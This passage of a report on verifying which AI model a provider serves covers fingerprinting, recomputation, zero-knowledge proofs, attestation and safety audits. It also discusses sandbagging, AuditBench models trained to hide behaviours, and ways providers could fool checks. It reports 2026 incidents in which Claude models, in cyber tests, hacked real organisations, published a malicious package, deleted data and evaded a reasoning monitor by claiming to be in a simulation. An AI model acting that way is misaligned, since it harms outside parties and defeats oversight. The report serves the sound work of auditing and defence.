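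Other outside tests did worse. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell quantised models from the originals, but the classifiers were only around 50% accurate, the same as guessing. Asking a model its name fails too, because the provider can add a hidden instruction to claim another identity. Quantising a model hardly changes its scores on standard exams. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on one exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A provider can also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model.

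The probabilities that a model assigns to each word reveal much more about which model is running than the text does. Some providers return a few of these probabilities with each answer, but in March 2025 several, including Anthropic, returned none. A provider under suspicion can also stop returning them.

Cheating looks common among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer does not sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, a program that sends a model a set of chosen questions and matches its answers to a library of known models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 matched the wrong model. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

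To find out how far they could trust these results, the researchers built six services of their own, three honest and three dishonest.

| Test | Honest service wrongly flagged | Swap missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce about one mismatch, so most of the 11 mismatches are probably real. Four of them matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, which suggests careless routing or a limit of the library rather than cost-cutting.

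A correct match does not guarantee correct behaviour either. All three services passed the LLMmap check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model scored about 37% on a medical exam through them, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Attacks meant to extract harmful answers also worked less well through the resellers, so a safety researcher who tested the model through a reseller would have underestimated the risk of the official product.

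More recent methods aim to extract more information from fewer questions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) builds a fingerprint from one-word answers to trivial prompts, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the reasoning summaries that some services display.

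All these tests assume that the provider cannot tell an auditor from a customer. They also need trustworthy answers for comparison, which anyone can produce from an open-weight model but which must come from the developer if the model is closed. An outsider can therefore catch a reseller substituting another model for GPT-5, or notice that OpenAI's service has changed since last month, but cannot show that OpenAI was serving the approved version in the first place.

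### Why the same request gives different numbers

In a recomputation check, an inspector who holds the weights re-runs recorded requests. The main difficulty is that the results often differ slightly from the recorded ones even when the operator is honest.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a 16-bit format that many AI chips use. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −65,503, which the chip rounds to −65,504 because the format's values at that size are 32 apart, so the total is 0.

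A model's answer depends on billions of such additions. Their order varies with the chip's design, the software version and the number of other requests the chip is handling at the time. Badash and colleagues ran the same short multiplication on two Nvidia chips and got 0 on the L40S and 0.0020 on the A100.

Differences this small can still change the text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and when two candidates are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide which one it picks, and everything after that may differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which engineers sent one request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off and received 80 different answers. An inspector who required identical text would therefore accuse nearly every operator, including honest ones.

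### Recomputation with a tolerance

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare the model's internal numbers instead of its text. Rounding affects small numbers more than large ones, so their method looks only at the largest:

1. While the model answers, the provider takes the numbers in its last internal layer and keeps the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens.
2. The provider compresses these into a record of 258 bytes and stores it with the answer.
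3. The inspector feeds the request and the finished answer through the declared model in a single pass. This is much faster than writing the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
4. The inspector compares the two sets of numbers and accepts the answer if the differences stay below fixed limits.

One of TOPLOC's limits allows up to 38 of the 128 exponents to disagree, where an exponent is the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. Honest runs across different chips and software had at most 28 disagreements. Running a different model produced at least 125, and secretly adding an instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after studying the honest runs, so it might well make a few on new machines.

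The method adds 0.26 milliseconds per token for the provider. The *INTELLECT-2* project (2025) used it while training a model with help from computers its organisers did not control. The project's checks ran up to 100 times faster than the work being checked, and machines that failed lost their reward.

TOPLOC shows that the approved model produces certain internal numbers when given a certain text, but not that the approved model wrote the text. This gap matters a great deal for rules on deployment, because a provider could let an unrestricted model write the answer and then run the approved model over it once to create a record that passes. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They also found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit operation, so the method may miss a switch to 8-bit, one of the most common ways to save money.

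Karvonen and colleagues close the gap by checking how the model chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software then adds random noise so that answers vary. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the provider uses an agreed seed, the inspector can reproduce the noise exactly. For each token, the inspector calculates

z = score + temperature × noise,

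where the temperature is a setting that controls how random the answers are. The software should have picked the token with the highest z. If the provider's token is a different one, the inspector records how far its z falls short, averages these shortfalls over many tokens, and compares the average with that of honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models with 2,000 prompts, comparing honest set-ups on different machines with four kinds of violation for each model. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly, which leaves very little room to cheat. With false alarms limited to 1%, the method distinguished 4-bit models from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about a page of text. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, 8-bit storage of the model's working memory. A second version, which compares compressed internal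 numbers as TOPLOC does, detected the 4-bit models within two tokens, but like TOPLOC it cannot show who wrote the text.

The results were weaker for the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters. When honest runs came from a mixture of chips, the basic method could not detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. One software package also produced honest runs that differed from the rest by as much as some violations did, and the researchers left it out of their main baseline. Governments making an agreement would also have to decide which differences count as honest, and a party that wanted room to cheat would argue for counting more of them.

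Researchers disagree about whether any tolerance is safe against a deliberate attacker. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that recomputation in bfloat16 gives errors too large for meaningful guarantees, and demonstrates an attack that exploits the tolerance. Ong and Karvonen ran most of their tests in this 16-bit format. The attack does not refute their detection rates for ordinary quantisation, but it is a good reason for rival states not to rely on a tolerance when verifying each other's models.

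### Exact recomputation

Two groups have recently tried to eliminate the tolerance. Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's chips round and in what order they add, then reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. They needed to know only which chip had run the original computation.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, extended this to language models. He found that most of the apparent randomness is not random. If the conditions are the same, the chip gives the same result down to the last bit. The provider has to record five things:

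- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the format used
- how the model was divided among chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size, meaning the number of requests processed together at each step

The first four rarely change, and the last is one extra number per step. Cankaya then wrote a program that predicts every rounding decision on an ordinary processor. He tested it on one of the main components of Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, and it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers he compared.

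Exact matching could reveal some hidden work on a declared machine, which the tolerance-based checks may miss. If a provider secretly processed extra requests alongside the declared ones, the batch size would change, and the resulting rounding errors would usually change the last digits of the declared results. However, batch size stopped affecting the results when the model was reading requests longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some developers, including DeepSeek, also now use software designed to prevent batch size from affecting results, which removes this evidence entirely. An agreement could require providers to use software whose results vary with batch size.

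Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could check a large provider, because the inspector needs to check only a random sample of its requests. The program does not yet cover the "mixture of experts" design that most frontier models use, or chips from companies other than Nvidia. A few quantised models also use an operation that runs in a truly random order, so nobody can reproduce their results exactly.

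Every recomputation check requires the inspector, or a machine the inspector trusts, to hold the weights. This is no obstacle for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the check would have to run in a data centre that both sides trust, like the one Baker and colleagues outline. The exact version of the check also requires the developer to disclose its serving software, which may be a trade secret.

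### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the provider keep the weights. It shows that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about it. For a language model there are three stages:

1. **Commitment.** The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. **Proof.** After answering a request, the provider's computer produces a proof that the committed weights give this answer. To do so, it has to translate the whole model into equations.
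3. **Checking.** The inspector's computer checks the proof against the request, the answer and the string. This takes far less work than running the model.

The second stage is extremely slow. Gao and colleagues mention a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM (2024), running Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, takes 986 seconds for the commitment and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model. (Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as checking time, but proving time fits zkLLM's own headline figure of under 15 minutes per proof.) ZKTorch (2025), which can handle many kinds of model, needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the usual overhead at 1,000 to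 10,000 times the original computation.

Ong and colleagues calculate that a 2,000-token answer would take weeks to prove with zkLLM. They assume a separate proof for each token. One proof covering a single pass over the finished answer should be much quicker, but no provider with millions of users could prove every answer even then.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires proofs of only a few answers. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and the provider records the model's scores for each answer and commits to them. The auditor reveals which requests were tests only after this commitment, and then demands proofs.

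The system also deals with rounding. Earlier systems required the model to calculate in whole numbers, which is inefficient on AI chips. Guo and colleagues let the provider run the model normally and then prove how far its scores were from those of an ideal, unrounded calculation. If the provider runs the model it claims to run, rounding produces small distances in a stable pattern. Quantising the model spreads these distances out, and substituting a different model shifts them much further.

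The prototype slowed the service by about 1%. Guo and colleagues give an example in which a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and each test catches a dishonest answer only 1% of the time. About 3,000 proofs would then expose the provider with 95% probability. At zkLLM's speed, those proofs would take one machine four weeks, which a large company could easily afford.

The low cost depends on assumptions about the provider. Guo and colleagues assume that it cheats to save money, does so on at least 10% of requests, and would not pay extra to deceive the auditor. This describes a dishonest cloud company quite well, but not a ministry that uses a forbidden model for a few hundred sensitive requests a day. Catching the ministry would take many more proofs.

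### Attestation from sealed hardware

The fourth approach relies on the chip. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running. The procedure for a hosted model is roughly as follows:

1. The provider loads the serving software and the weights into the sealed area.
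2. The hardware computes a hash of what it has loaded, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one bit.
3. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key whose authenticity the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The customer's computer checks the signature, compares the hash with the published one, and only then sends a request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed area.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one Nvidia H100 running Llama 3 8B. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and the wait for the first token rose by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, throughput fell by 15%. A busy provider would therefore lose little throughput, although the results could differ for a frontier model spread over many chips.

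Attestation can also show that the product on sale uses the same model that was safety-tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes running tests in a trusted execution environment, which would keep both the model and the test questions secret, and then checking that the deployed service uses the same code and weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1 in this way. If EU inspectors used such a system, they could publish the hash of the model they had tested, and any customer could check that the service was running that model.

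Customers and inspectors have to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has tampered with the machine. Attackers with physical access to the hardware have weakened some of the guarantees. This may be acceptable when a bank rents a model from a reputable cloud company, but it is a serious weakness between rival states, because the inspected state controls the chips and may also distrust their foreign manufacturer.

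An attestation also covers only the machine that signed it, so a provider could keep one attested server for inspectors and route everyone else to a different one. The best protection is for each customer's software to require an attestation every time it connects, much as browsers check a website's certificate.

### Choosing a method

For open-weight models hosted by other companies, shared-seed recomputation is the best current option because anyone can obtain the weights and the method adds little overhead. For a closed model under a domestic regulator, attestation looks more practical because the developer keeps its weights and the state can punish tampering. Rival states would do better with exact recomputation in a jointly controlled data centre, which does not require trusting the inspected party's chips, but this method must first be extended to frontier models. None of these methods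 can find a copy of a model on an undeclared machine.

Regulators would also have to define "the model" to include more than its weights, because many of the safeguards on a hosted service are separate from them. If the approved hash covers only the weights, a provider could turn off its safeguard classifier and still pass the check. The hash or the recorded log should also cover the classifier and any hidden instructions.

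These methods show which computation ran, but not whether it was safe. If an approved model explains to a user how to attack a power station, even a perfect check will confirm only that the approved model gave the explanation.

| Method | What it proves | What stays secret | Overhead | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers from outside | Answers to the test prompts resemble those of the genuine model | Weights and other users' requests | Under $1 per audit in the Llama tests; nothing for the provider | Usable now, but easy for a prepared cheat to evade |
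| Recomputation of internal numbers (TOPLOC) | The approved model gives the recorded numbers for this text, whoever wrote it | Nothing about the checked requests or the weights | About 8 bytes and 0.26 milliseconds per token, plus one fast pass to check | In practical use on a decentralised training project |
| Recomputation with a shared seed (DiFR) | The approved model, with this seed, would have written almost exactly this text | As for TOPLOC | One fast pass to check; the provider only has to use an agreed seed | Software available for open-weight models |
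| Exact recomputation | The declared model, software and type of chip produce these exact numbers | As for TOPLOC, and the provider must also disclose its software | A short log, plus tens to hundreds of ordinary processors | Prototype for small models on Nvidia chips |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer, or scores within a stated distance of it | Weights | 1,000 to 10,000 times the original computation for each proved answer; about 1% overall if the provider proves only a small sample | Research prototypes |
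| Attestation | A sealed area on a genuine chip loaded the published software and weights | Weights, and potentially users' requests, even from the provider | 3% to 16% on a single H100 | Chips on sale; not yet secure enough against a state that owns them |

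## Tests and audits of whether a system meets a standard

Even if a provider can prove that it runs the approved model, someone still has to decide whether the model deserved approval. A statute may require "adequate" safeguards, but nobody can measure adequacy directly, so evaluators have to choose something measurable, set a pass mark and decide how much uncertainty to accept.

### From a standard to a test

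Suppose a regulator wants to prevent a hosted model from helping strangers black out a city. An evaluator would have to settle five things:

1. the harm, here a cyberattack on a power grid by someone who could not otherwise carry it out
2. what to measure, either a capability (can the model break into grid control software?) or a safeguard (does the service block requests to do so?)
3. a threshold, such as blocking at least 99% of those requests
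4. a procedure, which fixes the requests, the languages, the software settings and who grades the answers
5. a margin of error

Whether to test a model's capabilities or its safeguards depends on how the developer releases it. For an open-weight model, only the capability test is of much use, because users can remove the safeguards.

The hardest step in designing a test is choosing a measurement that reflects the harm. A model might do well on exam questions about control software and still fail at a real attack. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the first best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies in nine countries and the EU. It tells evaluators to first define what they are measuring and to explain why their chosen questions are relevant to it. It also warns that evaluators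 who use automated grading are tempted to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

### How many trials a 99% claim needs

A standard might require a safeguard classifier to block at least 99% of requests for help with attacking a power grid. If an auditor sends n such requests, chosen at random, a classifier that blocks exactly 99% would block them all with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n reaches 299. Blocking all 299 requests therefore supports the claim that the classifier meets the standard with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, a test that allows one miss needs 473 requests, and one that allows two needs 628. Blocking 99 out of 100 requests supports only a claim that the classifier blocks at least about 95%.

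The auditor has to fix these numbers in advance, since adding requests until the result looks good would pass too many weak classifiers. Small tests also fail many good ones:

| Requests sent | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if it blocks exactly 99% | If it blocks 99.5% | If it blocks 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 4% | 79% | Over 99% |

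These tests put the burden of proof on the developer. If the regulator had to prove a breach with the same confidence, it would need to find at least seven misses in 299 requests. With one to six misses, neither side could prove its case, so a law that sets a threshold should also specify whether the developer must prove compliance or the regulator must prove a breach.

The arithmetic assumes that the requests are independent. Suppose the auditor writes 30 requests and rewords each one ten times. If the classifier recognises one version, it will probably recognise the others. The effective sample size is

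n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 requests are worth only about 55, and a perfect score supports a claim of about 95%. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, made this correction to their own results. Their AI auditor found a planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but its three runs on each model always agreed, so they counted 24 results instead of 72. The 95% interval around their 96% success rate then ran from 80% to 99%.

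A classifier that blocks everything would pass all these tests. The standard therefore also needs to limit how often the classifier blocks legitimate requests, such as questions from engineers who protect the grid. China, for example, sets a 5% limit on unnecessary refusals by chatbots.

### Known attacks and new ones

A random sample of attacks supports claims only about the collection it came from. In practice, auditors draw on published attacks, which the developer may have used to train its classifier. If so, a perfect score shows only that the classifier recognises those attacks.

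Real attackers also keep trying until something works, rather than choosing requests at random. If a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. That person can then publish the successful wording for others to use.

Even translating an attack can change a test's result. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open-weight models in ten languages. The models generally resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) less well in languages other than English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts.

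Auditors can partly test a system's resistance to new attacks by keeping some attacks secret from the developer and paying skilled testers to invent others. They can then report the testers' effort along with the score, for example that five experts found no successful attack in 200 hours. This is better evidence of resistance to new attacks than a percentage score, although another expert might still succeed quickly.

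### What auditors can find at each level of access

Most outside auditors of commercial models have only been able to send requests and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too little because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
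|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's requests | Standard tests and attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Attacks guided by those numbers |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Faster automated attacks, study of the model's internal workings, and retraining to reveal hidden abilities |
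| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Tracing a problem to its cause and checking how the developer tested |

Developers can give auditors white-box access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but cannot copy the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because this access gives direct evidence about the system.

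Later experiments suggest that more access helps less than Casper and colleagues hoped, at least with current tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

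The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many opening passages, which the suspect model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This counts as black-box access, but public chatbots do not normally allow it. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did less well. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, and made almost no difference on models trained from sample conversations.

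One explanation is that the investigator was bad at using the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes ignored them or could not tell useful evidence from noise. The investigator was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might use the same access better. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to admit it knew the user's gender, even though its internal activity during the refusal showed clear signs of the answer. Deeper access can therefore reveal something that a model's answers conceal, but auditors are not yet good at using it.

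Liu and Yang's 96% success rate came from queries alone, on much simpler models that predict stroke outcomes from 25 medical facts. The flaws were large, and the researchers had told the auditor which three kinds of problem to look for. The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of its 1,089 checkable reports, 60% failed a check that the researchers had set in advance. Most of these described real but small effects, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. A regulator who used such an auditor would need to check each finding with a program before accusing anyone.

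Questioning a model cannot reveal what its developer did with it, so an auditor needs internal records and interviews to learn whether staff skipped a test or ignored a warning. This is the best argument for outside-the-box access, and the AuditBench results do not weaken it.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can both conclude "no serious problems found" after very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much readers should rely on such a statement.

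| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Available |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some internal access, records and staff interviews | Carelessness; flattering selection of test results; practice that departs from policy | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed systems | Early to mid-2026 |
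| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden uses of a model | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

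Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They recommend that audits cover the whole company, including its internal models and the security of its model weights, because an accurate report on one product can give a false impression of the rest.

An AAL-1 audit is estimated to cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the upper levels several million dollars a year, though all these figures are very uncertain. An AAL-2 audit would cost the Toronto company about 0.01% of its €10 billion annual revenue. Secrecy and a shortage of qualified auditors seem to be bigger obstacles than cost.

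AAL-2 may be enough for a domestic regulator who can punish a company for lying, but it depends on the company not actively deceiving the auditor. Rival governments could not trust each other to meet that condition. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for uses such as US-Chinese agreements, but considered it infeasible at the time.

### When several countries test the same model

For countries to accept each other's certificates, their testers should get similar results from the same model. The International Network, whose members include the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and Singapore but not China, has run three joint exercises, mainly to try out the testing methods.

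In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the scores:

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading, with some unanswerable questions | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

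The gap in mathematics came from limits on answer length and from the software that extracted the final answer. The institutes found this only by sharing code and records. On the reading test, the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining the instructions. If a regulator had set the pass mark at 80, the model would have passed in Washington but failed in London and Singapore.

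In a test of dangerous abilities, a low score suggests that a model is safe. A country that puts little effort into drawing out a model's abilities will therefore tend to judge it safer than it is, and mutual recognition would require other countries to accept that finding.

The multilingual exercise showed that some standards that apply in one country do not apply in another. Canadian evaluators marked the Cantonese answers, and one prompt asked for help with breaching the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". Under Canadian law, the copyright had expired in 2016, so the system had no breach to refuse. The exercise also found that an AI grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The AI grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Even a grader that was wrong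 only 5% of the time would be no use for checking whether a system meets a 99% threshold, because the grader's errors could far outnumber the system's failures.

The third exercise tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe tasks involving fraud and leaks of private data. In one example, a model was asked to find a fake passport. According to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, the two models' best pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%. Some failures were harmless, since an agent that refused a legitimate task also failed. The AI graders disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, more often than in the earlier exercise.

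A separate part of that exercise measured hacking ability. Changing one tool or instruction made little difference, but the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A stronger model might have worked around those faults. If auditors do not read the records of failed attempts, they can conclude that a model is safe when it failed because the test was broken.

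These results support mutual recognition for a limited set of tests. Countries could accept each other's measurements of a model's abilities if they used the same code, shared full records and first got matching results on a reference model. They are much further from recognising each other's tests of safeguards or agents, which the network's 2026 guide does not cover. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that reports should state their uncertainty and let others repeat the work, but leave open how to test a complete system, with its filters and tools.

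Politics could also interfere. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), says its AI centre will use the network's discussions to promote good measurement and to "advocate for U.S. interests".

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform worse on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A good result is then weak evidence of how the model will behave once deployed.

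Making tests more realistic reduces the problem. Seah and colleagues recommend that simulated tools copy the formats of real platforms, partly so that models are less likely to notice the simulation. Auditors can also look for signs of sandbagging inside the model, as they would under AAL-2, or retrain it to see whether a hidden ability appears. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice provides for companies to give evaluators such access. Records of how the model behaves with real users are a useful check on the results, but they exist only after some form of deployment.

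A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test, which caused damage outside the laboratory in 2026.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth, and published a detailed assessment in September. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but the outside partner that built the tests had misconfigured them and left the connection open.

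In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account at PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

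Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with stronger evidence that the systems were real, the model more readily acknowledged possible harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

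Anthropic had not predicted any of this from its earlier tests, because none had combined mixed evidence about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so these runs don't show what they would do on a real network.

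Better isolation would probably have prevented the four incidents, and Anthropic now sets requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic also has monitors that can block a harmful action as it happens, and these reliably caught the same behaviour in later trials. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Isolation is not always available. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the British institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

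This conflicts with the case for more auditing. Auditors need versions without safeguards to learn what a model can do, so each additional auditor adds another place where such a version might escape control. Governments could license testing sites, as they license laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and require a check of the network connection before every run. That would leave fewer qualified auditors, at least initially, but the trade-off seems reasonable for tests of hacking ability. Tests that only involve asking a model questions would not need these precautions.

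### When the system changes after the audit

Suppose the grid classifier passes its test in March, and in April the company relaxes it because engineers complain about blocked questions. The audit report is now wrong, although the model's weights haven't changed. Adding a tool, changing the hidden instructions or sending some users to a different model can also make the report wrong. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

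Under one proposal, each audit report would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them changes. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the live service for changes. Attestation could confirm that the classifier and its settings are the ones the auditor tested.

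It is hard to decide which changes should cancel a certificate. Companies adjust their services constantly, so no certificate would stay valid if every adjustment cancelled it. A workable rule might resemble the EU's exception for planned changes, but also require the company to rerun a set of tests after each change and the auditor to replace some of those tests regularly.

### Who pays the auditor

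An auditor whose income depends on the company it examines has a reason to be lenient. The company can also influence the result by choosing the auditor, the timing and what the auditor may publish. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, avoid relying on one client and wait before moving to or from a job at a company they audit. They would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above, and they propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

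The investigation of Anthropic's incidents shows both the access a voluntary arrangement can provide and its limits. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to records and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but the company could refuse an extension.

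Government testers avoid commercial pressure but may have other conflicts of interest. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified standard for a model's hacking abilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from the developers they would assess. However, these centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Their findings might satisfy American companies, but a foreign government would have good reason to want its own experts to take part.

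## Measured compliance with rules and pledges

An audit examines one company or system at a time. To measure compliance across many companies, researchers have counted how many employers posted a required notice, how many image generators marked their output, and how many pledges each company could show it had kept. Most worked only from public material and had no power to demand documents.

### New York's hiring law

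New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose between job applicants or candidates for promotion. Since July 2023, they have had to hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. They must also post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. These tools are much simpler than a frontier model, but the law was the first to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, so it has the longest compliance record.

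For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

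The result, 14 out of 267 or about 5%, is not a compliance rate. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides whether its own use meets this test. Two firms can use the same software and have different duties to publish an audit, depending on how much weight each gives the score. An employer with no audit online may have broken the law, may not use such a tool, may use one in a way the law does not cover, or may still be waiting for an auditor. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell which explanation is true.

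The compliance rate was 100% if only the 14 employers that posted audits used a covered tool, but about 10% if half of the 267 employers did. Wright and colleagues wrote to the employers to check these results, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One firm said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes other employers that stopped using them.

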